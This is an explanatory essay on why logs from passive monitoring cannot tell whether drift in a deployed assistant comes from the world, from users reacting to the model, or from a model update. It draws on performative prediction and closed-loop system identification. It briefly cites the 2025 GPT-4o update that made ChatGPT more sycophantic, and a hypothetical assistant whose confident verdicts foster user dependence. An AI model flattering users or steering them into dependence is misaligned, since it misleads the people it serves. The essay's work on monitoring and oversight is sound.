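# Why passive monitoring cannot identify the cause of drift under feedback

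## Three causes of drift and what it means to tell them apart

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of an AI system's inputs, outputs or outcomes, measured against a reference period. Organisations usually look for it by passive monitoring, which is watching the logged inputs, outputs and outcomes without altering what the system does. Passive monitoring is good at detecting drift, but finding the cause is harder, especially under feedback, where a system's outputs affect its own later inputs or the outcomes people judge it by. A weather model has little feedback because its forecasts do not change the weather, while a chat assistant with millions of regular users may have a great deal.

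Over a year, the logs of such an assistant might show the share of conversations in which users ask it to make a personal decision for them, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner, rising from 4% to 7%. These figures are invented, but the requests are ordinary. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, found that roughly 6% of the conversations in its sample were about what the user should do in their own life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found related behaviour rising in user feedback on the same assistant.

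The rise could be a world change, meaning a change in inputs or outcomes that would have happened whatever the model had done. For example, layoffs might spread, therapists' waiting lists might get longer, or people might get into the habit of asking machines for advice by using another company's product. In that case, the remedy is to update the baseline, because last year's reference period no longer describes the public. An operator who keeps measuring against it will keep getting alarms about a change the model did not cause.

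The drift could also come from a model-caused user change, meaning a change in who uses the system, or in how they behave, that would not have happened without the model's outputs. Perhaps the assistant gave quick, confident verdicts, so people who liked verdicts came back with bigger questions and people who wanted an argument went elsewhere. In this case the operator has to change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a change of this kind. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons, but leave the answer to the user.

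The cause may also be a model change, meaning that retraining, replacement or reconfiguration has altered how the system turns a given input into an output. For example, a new version might end its replies by offering to choose for the user, and users accept. The obvious remedy is to roll the version back. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

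Choosing the wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing. If the assistant is making its users dependent and the operator only updates the baseline, the dependence counts as normal and the alarm stops. If the economy caused the rise, a rollback deprives everyone of the new version's improvements while the metric keeps rising. Even if a bad update is the cause, a rollback may come too late to undo its effects fully, because users have already formed new habits.

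The line can rise even when none of these causes is present. Companies often count such conversations with an automated classifier, and a new classifier may count more kinds of conversation as personal decisions. This is an example of measurement change, a change in how the system is scored or sampled. If the old conversations still exist, the operator can check whether a new classifier contributed to the rise by running it on them.

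### The loop, and what the log keeps

A user types a question (the input), and the model replies (the output). The user then takes the advice or ignores it, tells a friend about the assistant or stops using it, and these choices affect which questions arrive next month. A system that keeps learning has a second feedback path, through the model itself. The user's rating of the reply goes into a training set, the company trains a new version on it, and the new version answers the same question differently. In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believes that its changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

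*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes an existing classification of feedback loops that includes sampling loops, in which decisions change which groups remain in the data, and individual loops, in which decisions change the people themselves. An assistant can easily have both at once, and either can raise the same monthly percentage.

Loops can also be either self-fulfilling or self-negating. In one of the review's hospital examples, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In another, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction counts as an error. A flat series therefore doesn't prove that a model has no effect, because a self-negating loop can cancel a rise that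 would otherwise have appeared.

The operator of an assistant typically records the time of each conversation, the version that answered, the user's words, the reply, any rating the user left, and whether the account was used again. An analyst can use these records to calculate almost any percentage by month, version or topic. The log does not show what the user would have asked next if the reply had been different. It also contains nothing about people who never signed up, and little about users' conversations with other people. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but the company concluded that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead.

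### Drift from inside and outside the loop

Performativity is the machine learning term for the effect of a model's predictions or outputs on the data or outcomes it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the idea's earlier history in economics. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast could still come true if outcomes respond to it continuously.

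*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the machine-learning version. Its opening example is a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, so a different model may produce different data. When nobody notices this effect, it looks like any other shift in the data, and the usual response is to retrain, whatever the cause.

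The formalism assumes that a model produces the same D(θ) whenever it is deployed. This excludes world change and keeps the mathematics manageable, but operators doing the monitoring cannot count on the world staying the same.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift performative when a predictive model induces it and intrinsic when it has other sources, and notes that a data stream can contain both. Ordinary drift detectors respond to either kind but cannot distinguish them. Fybish and Susnjak make the same distinction between endogenous shifts, which arise inside the feedback loop, and exogenous shifts, which arise outside it. For example, a triage model that alters who turns up at a hospital causes an endogenous shift in its patients, while an ageing population causes an exogenous one.

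World change comes from outside the feedback loop, while model-caused user change comes from inside it. Model change can come from either. It comes from outside when engineers switch models to save money, and from inside when the company retrains on ratings that the previous version elicited, since users then influence the new model through their ratings.

### Why more data do not settle the matter

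A causal quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Estimation is the separate task of approximating that quantity from finite data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes statistical inference as being about how to learn from data, and identification as being about what one can learn from them.

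*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) gives the classic illustration. In a market for a single good, each observation is a price and a quantity, the point where a demand line crosses a supply line. Both lines shift for unobserved reasons, so the data form a cloud of crossing points, and many pairs of slopes fit that cloud equally well. Koopmans imagines a prankster who mixes two thirds of the true demand equation with one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand. Every data point satisfies this false equation, so without some further assumption about the unobserved shifts, no number of observations will distinguish it from the true one.

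The assistant's operator is in much the same position. Sampling a hundred million conversations instead of a million would give a more precise estimate of the 7%, but it would not help determine how much of the three-point rise came from each possible cause. Formal proofs establish this for systems under feedback.

Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls a causal effect identifiable under a set of assumptions if those assumptions make the observed distribution compatible with only one value of the effect. The book includes a table of twenty heart patients, some of whom received a transplant. If the data come from an observational study, they are compatible with the transplant lowering the risk of death, raising it or having no effect, depending on how unmeasured risk factors are distributed between treated and untreated patients. The analyst needs an assumption from outside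 the table to choose among these possibilities.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what its value would otherwise have been. For example, the company could serve last year's version to everyone in June, whatever they ask. If last year's version merely happened to be running in June, that would be weaker evidence, because whatever led the company to leave it running may also have affected the users.

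Confounding occurs when something influences both the treatment and the outcome, producing an association between them that is not the treatment's effect. Doctors give scarce donor hearts to the sickest patients, so transplants can be associated with more deaths even if they save lives. A company has the same problem if it releases a chattier assistant every January, when many people are rethinking their jobs anyway.

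Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that similar cases receive different outputs with positive probability. A credit model that always gives the same score to the same file violates it, because no comparable applicant ever got another score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2022) shows that, in general, the effect of such scores on outcomes cannot be identified from data collected under that model alone. Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, which looks like overlap, but the randomness is of little use if every possible reply to "should I quit?" amounts to yes.

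### The comparison behind "the cause"

With these terms, the operator can ask exactly how the series would have moved between the reference month and now if the model had been absent, or if the operator had kept it at its reference version, while everything outside the loop ran as it did.

Those two questions can have different answers even when the world doesn't change. A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows this. Each case has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The model gives the case a score of 1/2 + θX, and the outcome then occurs with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the world's contribution and ε is the strength of the performative effect. We set μ = 0.24 and ε = 0.2, and look only at cases with X = +1.

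When θ = 0, every case gets a score of one half, which is the closest this example comes to having no model, and the outcome occurs 74% of the time. A model fitted to those records has θ = 0.24, and deploying it raises the rate to 78.8%. Retraining on the new records gives θ = 0.288 and a rate of about 79.8%. Further rounds bring the rate to 80%, where it stays because retraining then returns the same model.

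The rate has risen by six points while μ has stayed constant. The model caused all six points compared with having no model, and retraining caused only 1.2 of them compared with keeping the first version fixed, since the other 4.8 would have occurred without retraining.

In the assistant's case, the world will usually change as well, and the causes can then form a chain. For example, layoffs lead more people to bring the assistant questions about work. Anxious users give a thumbs-up to decisive answers, the company trains on those ratings, and the next version is more decisive, so more people ask it to decide for them. The rise in such requests may well have required the layoffs, the users' preference for decisive answers, and the retraining. If so, each counts as a cause, and the shares of the rise that people assign to them can add up to more than 100%. The question of what "the cause"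 was has no definite answer until someone specifies what the rise is being compared with.

Without an assistant, there are no requests to it to count, so a comparison with an absent model requires the analyst to choose a substitute measure. This could be how often the same people would have taken such decisions to friends or to a rival product, or how often they would have asked an assistant that declines to decide. These two measures may give different results.

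The right comparison depends on the remedy the operator is considering. For a rollback, the operator needs to know what the previous version would do with today's users and their current habits, not what would have happened if the update had never gone out. For a change in the model's behaviour, the operator needs to compare the current model with one that answers these questions differently. To update the baseline, the operator needs to know how much of the rise would have happened under any model.

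## Proof that the same records fit different causes

Each of the operator's remedies depends on how users would behave under some other model. A two-equation example proves that the current model's records may not be enough to determine this, however many the operator keeps.

Let x(t) be the number of requests, in thousands, in which users ask the assistant to make a decision for them in week t. Let y(t) be the number of those requests that it answers with a verdict instead of with questions or considerations. The model stays fixed and gives verdicts at a constant rate k, so

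y(t) = k x(t).

The next week's requests depend on both quantities:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b y(t) + w(t).

Here a is the rate at which demand carries over from one week to the next, apart from the effect of verdicts. It reflects the state of the world, such as the job market. The coefficient b is the effect of the model: the number of extra requests each verdict brings the following week, because the same user comes back or tells a friend. The last term, w(t), is independent random noise that averages zero.

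Putting the first equation into the second gives

x(t+1) = (a + bk) x(t) + w(t).

The numbers a and b now appear only in the sum a + bk. Any two pairs of values for a and b with the same sum give the same probability to every possible series of requests. The series of verdicts adds no information, because it is always k times the series of requests. An analyst with unlimited records could learn k, the sum and the behaviour of the noise, but could not work out a or b.

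Suppose the assistant gives a verdict in half of the cases, so k = 0.5, and the analyst finds that a + bk = 1.02, so requests grow by 2% a week. Under one explanation, the world account, a = 1.02 and b = 0, so the outside world produces all the growth and verdicts have no effect. Under another, the feedback account, a = 0.92 and b = 0.2, so interest fades by 8% a week, but every five verdicts bring in one more request.

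After a week with 100,000 requests and 50,000 verdicts, the world account predicts 102,000 requests for the next week. The feedback account predicts 92,000 plus 10,000, which is also 102,000. If 105,000 arrive, the extra 3,000 is noise under both accounts. Their errors are identical every week, so no test of fit can favour one over the other.

Two causal accounts that predict exactly the same logged data are called observationally equivalent. Economists were using the term by the 1970s, for example in Sargent's *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975).

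The accounts predict different results as soon as someone changes the model. The table also includes a damping account (a = 1.12, b = −0.2), in which a verdict satisfies people and they stop asking.

| Account | a | b | Weekly change when half of requests get a verdict | When a quarter do | When none do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.02 | 0 | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| Feedback | 0.92 | 0.2 | +2% | −3% | −8% |
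| Damping | 1.12 | −0.2 | +2% | +7% | +12% |

If the operator started from 100,000 weekly requests and removed verdicts altogether, weekly requests after twelve weeks would be about 127,000 on the world account, 37,000 on the feedback account and 390,000 on the damping account. The operator therefore cannot tell even the direction of the model's effect from the records. Nor can the operator use them to choose a safe remedy, because changing k in either direction slows growth on some of the accounts that fit the records and speeds it up on others.

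### The original result in control theory

Control engineers met this problem much earlier. A regulator, such as a thermostat, measures what a process is doing and adjusts it. Engineers often want to know how the process would behave without the regulator, but switching it off may be dangerous or expensive. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) notes that plants, heating systems and water systems usually collect data around the clock to monitor safety and performance. Engineers do not always use these data to identify the process, because feedback makes identification harder.

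*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) sets out when such data are sufficient to identify a process. In its terms, the assistant's users are the process and the model is the regulator. Its Example 2.2 has the same structure as the two equations above. In the notation used here, adding any number γ to b and subtracting γk from a gives an equally good fit, so a line of parameter values fits the data. Setting γ = 0.2 turns the world account into the feedback account.

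Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the regulator's setting does not help. However closely an AI company studies its model's weights and instructions, it learns only how the model turns requests into replies. In the example this is k, which the company can already get from the log. It still does not know how people react to the replies.

Example 2.1 in the same paper concerns methods that measure how two signals vary together without specifying which one drives the other. If an analyst plots the assistant's weekly requests against its verdicts, the points lie exactly on a line, with two requests for every verdict. That ratio is 1/k, the inverse of the model's reply rule, so it does not show that each verdict generates two requests. Gustavsson and colleagues show that correlation and spectral methods recover the inverse of the feedback when applied directly to such a loop.

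Estimates from a feedback system can be wrong even when their error bars are narrow. Linköping University gives its students 10,000 measurements from a feedback system whose true behaviour is known. Because noise has travelled around the loop, spectral analysis produces a peak that does not exist in the real system, with low estimated uncertainty. The students can recover the true system with a better method, but their data include a varying signal from outside the loop, which the assistant's log lacks. If the analyst of that log specifies the causal order correctly, the misleading 2 disappears, but the whole line of values for a and b still fits.

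Example 2.3 shows why the analyst cannot discover the mistake afterwards. A fixed reply rule is an equation that holds in every row of the log, in this case y(t) − 0.5x(t) = 0. Because the left side is always zero in the log, adding any multiple of it to an account leaves the account's predictions for those rows unchanged. Adding 0.2 times the left side to the world account gives the feedback account. Koopmans's prankster did something similar when he mixed the supply equation into the demand equation.

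The analyst can also add the zero from an earlier week:

x(t+1) = 1.02 x(t) + 0.2 [y(t−1) − 0.5 x(t−1)] + w(t).

In this version, users take an extra week to respond to a verdict, and the fit is the same. So we cannot tell from the log when people react to the model, either.

Testing on fresh data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, cannot distinguish the two accounts. If an analyst fits the feedback account to records from January to June and it predicts July to December well, the world account will predict those months equally well. As long as the same model is running, new data can test whether a and b sum to 1.02, but not how that total is divided between them.

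van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, give the condition for systems with many variables. Suppose that n numbers describe the state of the users and m numbers describe the model's replies. The analyst writes each number's history as a row of a table. The data identify a linear system only if the n + m rows are all linearly independent, meaning that no row is a fixed combination of the others. In the assistant's case there are two rows, such as 100, 102, 104 for requests and 50, 51, 52 for verdicts. The second is half the first, and it will still be half the first after a thousand more weeks. Van Waarde and colleagues assume perfect, noise-free measurements, so better measurement would not solve the problem. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) has a recent example in which the input simply copies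 one component of the state, with the same result.

### Predictions that depend only on the features

All of these examples are linear, and real models seldom are. The earlier point about credit scores comes from Proposition 3 of *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, which covers deterministic models of any form. A person has features X, the model computes a prediction Ŷ = f(X), and the outcome Y may depend on both. The quantity of interest is

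M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

M is the average outcome for people with features x when an intervention (the "do") sets their prediction to ŷ. By the proposition, data collected under a deterministic f alone cannot identify M if predictions affect outcomes.

The proof constructs an alternative function, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which always uses f's prediction in place of ŷ. Every logged prediction was f(x), so h and M agree on all the data. They differ when a new model gives the same person a different prediction, because M's output then changes and h's does not.

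Suppose the bank gives everyone with a certain credit file a high-risk rating, and 30% of them default. Only 10% would have defaulted with a low-risk rating and a cheaper loan. Under the rival function, 30% default with either rating. The bank never gave anyone with that file a low-risk rating, so none of its records contradict the rival function.

The rival function describes a world in which predictions have no effect. The records of a deterministic model are therefore always compatible with the claim that the model changed nothing, unless the analyst makes a further assumption. The world account, with b = 0, is the same claim about the assistant.

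An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the model's effect on outcomes. The same paper simulated outcomes for 200,000 people using US census data. Each outcome was a linear function of the person's features, plus α times a prediction, plus noise. The prediction was itself a linear function of the features. A regression fitted on both the features and the prediction returned (1 + α) times the prediction, and so attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. By that formula, it would do so even if α were zero and the prediction had no effect. Under a different predictive model, the regression did worse than one fitted without the predictions.

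Variation in the records may not be enough to identify the cause of drift, even when the assistant gives verdicts to some users and questions to others. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) shows why, in a study of how to evaluate a new way of placing internet adverts from the logs of an old one.

The same proof applies to the assistant. Suppose that half of users' questions are about jobs and half are about relationships, and that the model always replies to job questions with verdicts and to relationship questions with questions of its own. Users with job questions come back, and users with relationship questions do not. If the operator swapped the two kinds of reply, nobody would return in one possible world, and everybody would return in another. Before the swap, the logs are identical in both worlds, and each kind of reply appears half of the time.

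Proposition 3 assumes that the distribution of features stays fixed, so the model can change what happens to people but not which people turn up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this setting outcome performativity and says the model influences each person's outcome only through its prediction for that person. The assumption suits a bank better than the assistant, because the assistant's drift is in its mix of requests. The a, b example does allow the inputs to change, but only linearly. Dropping the fixed-features assumption would not make identification possible, because the two functions in the proof would still be possible, along with many new ones.

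### Why a model change is easier to see

Of the three causes, only a model change alters the output for a given input, and the log records both. In the example, the analyst can calculate k for any week by dividing verdicts by requests. If k moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the model's behaviour has changed. With a real assistant, the analyst would compare replies to the same kind of request from before and after the suspected change. This requires full records of the inputs and enough overlap between old and new inputs to find matching cases.

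Without a record of the full inputs, a change in users can look like a change in the model. Suppose the model gives verdicts on 40% of questions about careers and 80% of questions about purchases. If three quarters of the questions are about careers, the overall verdict rate is 50%. If the two topics become equally common, the rate rises to 60%, even though the model treats every question as before. An operator who had kept only the monthly totals would see k rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and might roll back a version that hadn't caused the rise.

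Hidden memory causes a similar error. Many assistants store facts about a user and use them later, so the same typed question may get a different reply in June because of something the user told the assistant in March. The model's input includes these stored facts, its standing instructions and any documents it has looked up, and a log that omits them will make it look as if the model changed when it did not. The stored facts may come from conversations that the model steered, so an apparent new version of the model could be a delayed effect of the old version on its users.

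Sometimes the old logs contain no replies to compare with the new ones. If people begin uploading employment contracts and asking whether to sign them, and nobody did so last year, the analyst cannot tell from the records whether the previous version would have handled these requests differently.

Even perfect logs of a model change are not enough to determine how much of the drift the change caused. Suppose k rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and growth in requests rises from 2% to 4% a week. On the feedback account, the new k explains all of the faster growth, since 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.04. On the world account, the new k explains none of it, and a must have risen to 1.04 at about the same time. Ruling out this coincidence requires an assumption about how steady the world was that month, even though the coincidence may seem unlikely.

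### World change and user change

World change and model-caused user change are harder to separate because the operator sees both as a change in the inputs. Suppose k stays at 0.5 and growth again rises from 2% to 4% a week. Layoffs may have raised a by 0.02, or users may have come to rely more on the verdicts they get, raising b by 0.04. Either change adds 0.02 to a + bk.

The form of the drift does not identify its cause either. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a model can induce covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the features changes, or concept shift, in which the relationship between features and outcomes changes. But an ageing population also changes the features of a hospital's patients, and a new treatment can change how those features relate to survival.

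To describe data that contain both kinds of change, Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data distribution at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

As before, D(θ) is the response to the model, P_t is an outside distribution that the model does not affect, and α_t is the weight of P_t in the mixture. An operator who sees only the mixture cannot separate D(θ) from P_t. Suppose α_t is 0.5 and 7% of conversations ask for a decision. The share could be 4% in D(θ) and 10% in P_t, or the other way round. The operator usually does not know α_t either.

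An operator can freeze the model and attribute any further drift to the world only if people respond to a model immediately and then stop changing. This holds in the formula, where D(θ) stays the same for as long as the model does, but habits and word of mouth take longer. Under the feedback explanation, the model never changes, yet every week its verdicts turn what would have been an 8% decline into 2% growth.

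### What the result does not rule out

In the example, passive monitoring can still detect the 2% growth and the combined effect of the world and the model, a + bk. All three accounts in the table give the same forecast as long as the model doesn't change, so an operator who only wants to know how many servers to buy does not need to choose between them. Much of the theory of monitoring deals with such questions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) observes that the literature on sequential process control is mainly about observational quantities and seldom discusses causal inference.

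Other questions may also have answers that do not depend on the cause. Van Waarde and colleagues call data informative about a property if every system that fits the data has that property. In one of their examples, infinitely many systems fit the data, but all of them are controllable, meaning that suitable inputs could steer the system to any state. Keeping a model up to date may not require knowing the cause either. Lee and Zrnic prove that repeated retraining can follow a drifting environment closely if the outside part of the drift is slow, the response to the model is weak enough, and the loss meets some technical conditions. The retraining procedure does not have to separate the outside drift from the response to the model.

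The claim that logs cannot identify the cause "in general" means that they cannot do so without further assumptions. Gustavsson and colleagues single out one important case, in which the feedback is linear, noise-free and unchanging, and nobody adds a signal from outside. Identification is then impossible unless the analyst can restrict the form of the process, but the right restriction can be enough. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions for systems with one input and one output. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) finds that no added signal is necessary if the controller is complex or delayed enough compared with the process.

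In the assistant's case, a delay could let the analyst estimate a and bk separately. If the number of verdicts depended on the previous week's requests, so that y(t) = k x(t−1), then a would multiply this week's requests and bk would multiply last week's. But this assumes that demand has no two-week rhythm of its own. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) notes that causal models of performative effects typically need strong assumptions of this kind. The alternative is to intervene. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) do this by giving groups different predictions and comparing the outcomes.

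## Assumptions that restore identification without an experiment

In the assistant example, the records determine only the sum a + bk, where a reflects the world, b is the effect of each verdict and k is the share of requests that get one. An analyst can sometimes separate a from b without an experiment by assuming something about the users, the world or the model that the weekly totals do not show, but the result is then only as reliable as that assumption.

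### When the reply rule changes

Suppose the company releases a version that gives verdicts on 80% of requests, up from 50%, and weekly growth in requests goes from 2% to 8%. The analyst now has two equations:

a + 0.5b = 1.02

a + 0.8b = 1.08

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.3b = 0.06, so b = 0.2 and a = 0.92. The feedback account fits both periods, but the world account, which sets a = 1.02 and b = 0, does not.

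Gustavsson and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear processes that stay the same over time. If a process has n inputs and m outputs, and no signal enters from outside, the analyst needs records from at least 1 + n/m different feedback rules. With one kind of reply and one count of requests, two rules are enough. The analyst would need four to separate the effects of verdicts, clarifying questions and referrals to a professional on that count. The rules must also differ in the right way, so four versions that raised or lowered all three kinds of reply in proportion would not be enough.

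The theorem depends on the process staying the same. As before, b = 0 also fits if a rose at the same time, here from 1.02 to 1.08. More generally, if a changed by Δa at the release, then

b = (0.06 − Δa) / 0.3.

A change in the job market that added 0.03 to a would halve the estimate of b, from 0.2 to 0.1.

Such a coincidence is plausible because companies choose when to release a model. They may make an assistant more decisive because they see that users increasingly want decisions. A release also brings publicity, which attracts new users regardless of what the model tells them. The value of b may also change if people find the new version's verdicts more convincing.

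A third version provides a partial test. If a and b are constant, a version with k = 0.6 should produce growth of 4%. Growth of 7% would show that something else had changed. Growth of 4% would be weaker evidence that nothing else had changed, because a could have changed along with k. The evidence is stronger if the company switches back and forth between versions for reasons unrelated to demand and growth follows each time, because an outside cause would have to change with every switch. But users may keep the habits they formed under one version for months after it is replaced, so growth may not follow promptly even when the model is the cause.

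### Delays and complicated rules

One unchanging rule can also be enough if, as in the earlier example of a delay, it uses older information than demand itself depends on. The rule need not ignore the current week. Suppose a weekly update makes the assistant a little more decisive after a busy week, so that

y(t) = 0.4 x(t) + 0.1 x(t−1).

Putting this into the equation for next week's requests gives

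x(t+1) = (a + 0.4b) x(t) + 0.1b x(t−1) + w(t).

By assumption, last week's requests can affect next week's only through this week's requests and the model's replies. The coefficient on x(t−1) therefore identifies b. If the analyst finds coefficients of 1.00 and 0.02, then b = 0.2 and a = 0.92.

Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, give the exact condition for common linear models with one input and one output. Let n₁ be the number of past weeks of requests that directly affect next week's requests, and n₂ the number of past weeks of verdicts that do. Let m₁ be the number of earlier weeks of requests that the reply rule uses in addition to the current week, and m₂ the number of earlier weeks of its own verdicts that it uses. Without any outside signal, the data identify the process if and only if

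max(m₁ − n₁, m₂ − n₂) ≥ 0.

The original rule, y(t) = k x(t), uses nothing from earlier weeks, so the left side is −1 and the condition fails. Adding x(t−1) to the rule raises the left side to zero.

*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) extends the idea to systems with several inputs and outputs. If the feedback rule is complex enough, the analyst can identify the system using the noise already in it, without external excitation (variation put in from outside that does not depend on the system's state). This result assumes that there is a delay somewhere in the loop and that the true system is among the models the analyst considers. The analyst must also limit how complex those models can be.

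Identification fails if that limit is wrong. If demand has a two-week rhythm of its own, with strength a₂, the coefficient on x(t−1) is a₂ + 0.1b, and the observed 0.02 also fits b = 0 with a₂ = 0.02. Gevers and colleagues showed the same problem in simulations with 100,000 measurements. A simple feedback rule and a constant outside signal were enough to identify a model with four unknown coefficients. They then assumed less about the same process, allowing for two more coefficients that it did not need. The same set-up failed, and they had to replace the constant signal with a sine wave.

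Control theorists have disagreed about how much this matters. In the 1970s they often used a definition called strong system identifiability, which required a method to succeed with every model structure that could represent the true system, however complex. Under a single fixed linear feedback rule, meeting that definition requires outside signals. Bazanella and colleagues consider it unnecessarily strict, because in practice the user always limits the model's complexity. Setting a limit is reasonable for a factory, where engineers know the physics. Nobody knows comparably well how long a person's habit of consulting an assistant lasts, so the stricter definition is a better guide for that case. Analysts also cannot use the data to check the limit afterwards, because Gustavsson and colleagues show that an analyst needs to know the system's true order beforehand.

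Even when the assumption is right, the method can be very slow. Mišković, Karimi and colleagues warn in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that relying on noise alone may require an unreasonably long record. In the example, the analyst finds b by dividing a coefficient by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the coefficient by ten. With n weeks of records, the coefficient's standard error is about 1/√n, so that of b is about 10/√n. Reducing the standard error of b to 0.1, half the size of the effect, would take 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years.

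### Randomness already in the replies

A real assistant's verdict rate would not be exactly 50% every week. Suppose that one week it gives 53,000 verdicts on 100,000 requests, for reasons unrelated to its users. The world account still predicts 102,000 requests for the following week, but the feedback account now predicts 92,000 + 10,600 = 102,600. With enough such weeks, the analyst can tell the two accounts apart.

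*Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers, 2016) states the general principle. Under some technical conditions, data identify every link in a linear network if each signal has its own source of variation (noise or an external signal) and these sources are uncorrelated. In the original a, b example, requests have their own noise but verdicts have none.

The noise has to be independent, though. A wave of layoffs could shift this week's questions towards topics on which the assistant tends to give verdicts, and also bring in more requests next week. The analyst would attribute the extra requests to the verdicts, when the layoffs caused them. Weerts and colleagues show that their guarantee no longer holds when the disturbances of two signals are correlated, and that adding outside signals at both points can restore it. They also observe that independent noise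 becomes less realistic as networks grow. Their example is wind that affects all the temperature sensors in an area.

Proposition 4 of *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* applies the idea to individual people. The quantity of interest is again M(x, ŷ), the average outcome for features x and an imposed prediction ŷ. A new model has output overlap with the old one if, for every x, the old model had a positive probability of producing any set of predictions that the new one might produce. The old model's records then identify M for every prediction the new model would make. Suppose the old model rated people with a certain credit file purely at random, one in ten as low-risk and the rest as high-risk. If 10% of the low-risk group and 30% of the high-risk group default, the rating accounts for the 20-point difference, because nothing else distinguishes the groups.

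Some systems add noise to their predictions to protect privacy. Laplace noise, a common choice, gives every prediction some chance of occurring, so the records cover any new model's predictions. Noise with a limited range covers only models whose predictions are close to the old ones. In the paper's simulations on census data, even a little noise let a regression recover the effect of predictions when data were plentiful. With 5,000 training examples, the regression's errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's. Deliberate noise may also be unacceptable. A bank that randomised its ratings would in effect be charging people random interest rates, which regulators don't allow.

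Proposition 4 concerns a single prediction about a person, not a conversation, so we can only infer what the random wording of a language model's replies could identify. Suppose the model answers a certain prompt with a verdict in 80% of draws and with questions in the other 20%. Chance then decides which users with that prompt get a verdict, so comparing how many users in each group bring the assistant another personal decision within a week gives the effect of the verdict on returning.

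The company can estimate the probability of a verdict by running the same version on each logged prompt many times, so the analyst does not need many users with identical prompts. It can then weight each user by one divided by the probability of the kind of reply they got (here 1.25 for a verdict and 5 for questions) and compare the weighted return rates across all the prompts.

This assumption is easier to check than most because it concerns the company's own software. The random draws are independent of the job market. The log must contain the complete input, including any facts the assistant has stored about the user. The analyst should also use the first reply to each input, since people who dislike a reply can ask for another, and the one they keep reflects their preferences.

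The analyst would need records of individuals, because the randomness almost cancels out in weekly totals. If each of 100,000 requests has an independent 50% chance of getting a verdict, the number of verdicts typically varies by only about 160. With b = 0.2, that variation changes the next week's requests by about 32, far too few to notice among ordinary fluctuations.

Even where the possible replies differ, random sampling cannot show much about the effects of long-term habits. If the model gives a verdict 90% of the time, the chance that someone gets none in ten requests is one in ten billion, so the log will contain hardly anyone who has used an assistant that doesn't give verdicts.

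Randomizing replies independently for each person would also miss part of the effect that spreads between people. In an appendix, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* models a person's outcome as depending on their own prediction, with strength α, and on the average prediction among their neighbours, with strength β. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, raising one person's prediction by a point raises their outcome by 0.3, but raising everyone's by a point raises it by 0.4. Independent randomization would measure something close to 0.3, while a new release would produce the 0.4 effect because it changes everyone's predictions.

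### A model more complex than the process it affects

Proposition 5 of the same paper needs no randomness. It relies on the model's predictions having a more complicated shape than any direct effect of a person's features. In the paper's Example 3.1, the outcome is linear in a feature x and a prediction ŷ, while the prediction includes a squared term:

Y = αx + βŷ

ŷ = γx² + ξx

The analyst knows γ and ξ and fits α′x + β′ŷ. To match the data, the fitted values must satisfy

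α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ

β′γ = βγ.

If γ is positive, the equation for the squared term gives β′ = β, so α′ = α. If γ is zero, that equation becomes 0 = 0, which leaves one equation for two unknowns, as in the a, b example.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, and the data show Y = 2.4x + 0.2x². The analyst has assumed x has no squared effect of its own, so all the curvature must come from the prediction. This gives β = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and α = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.

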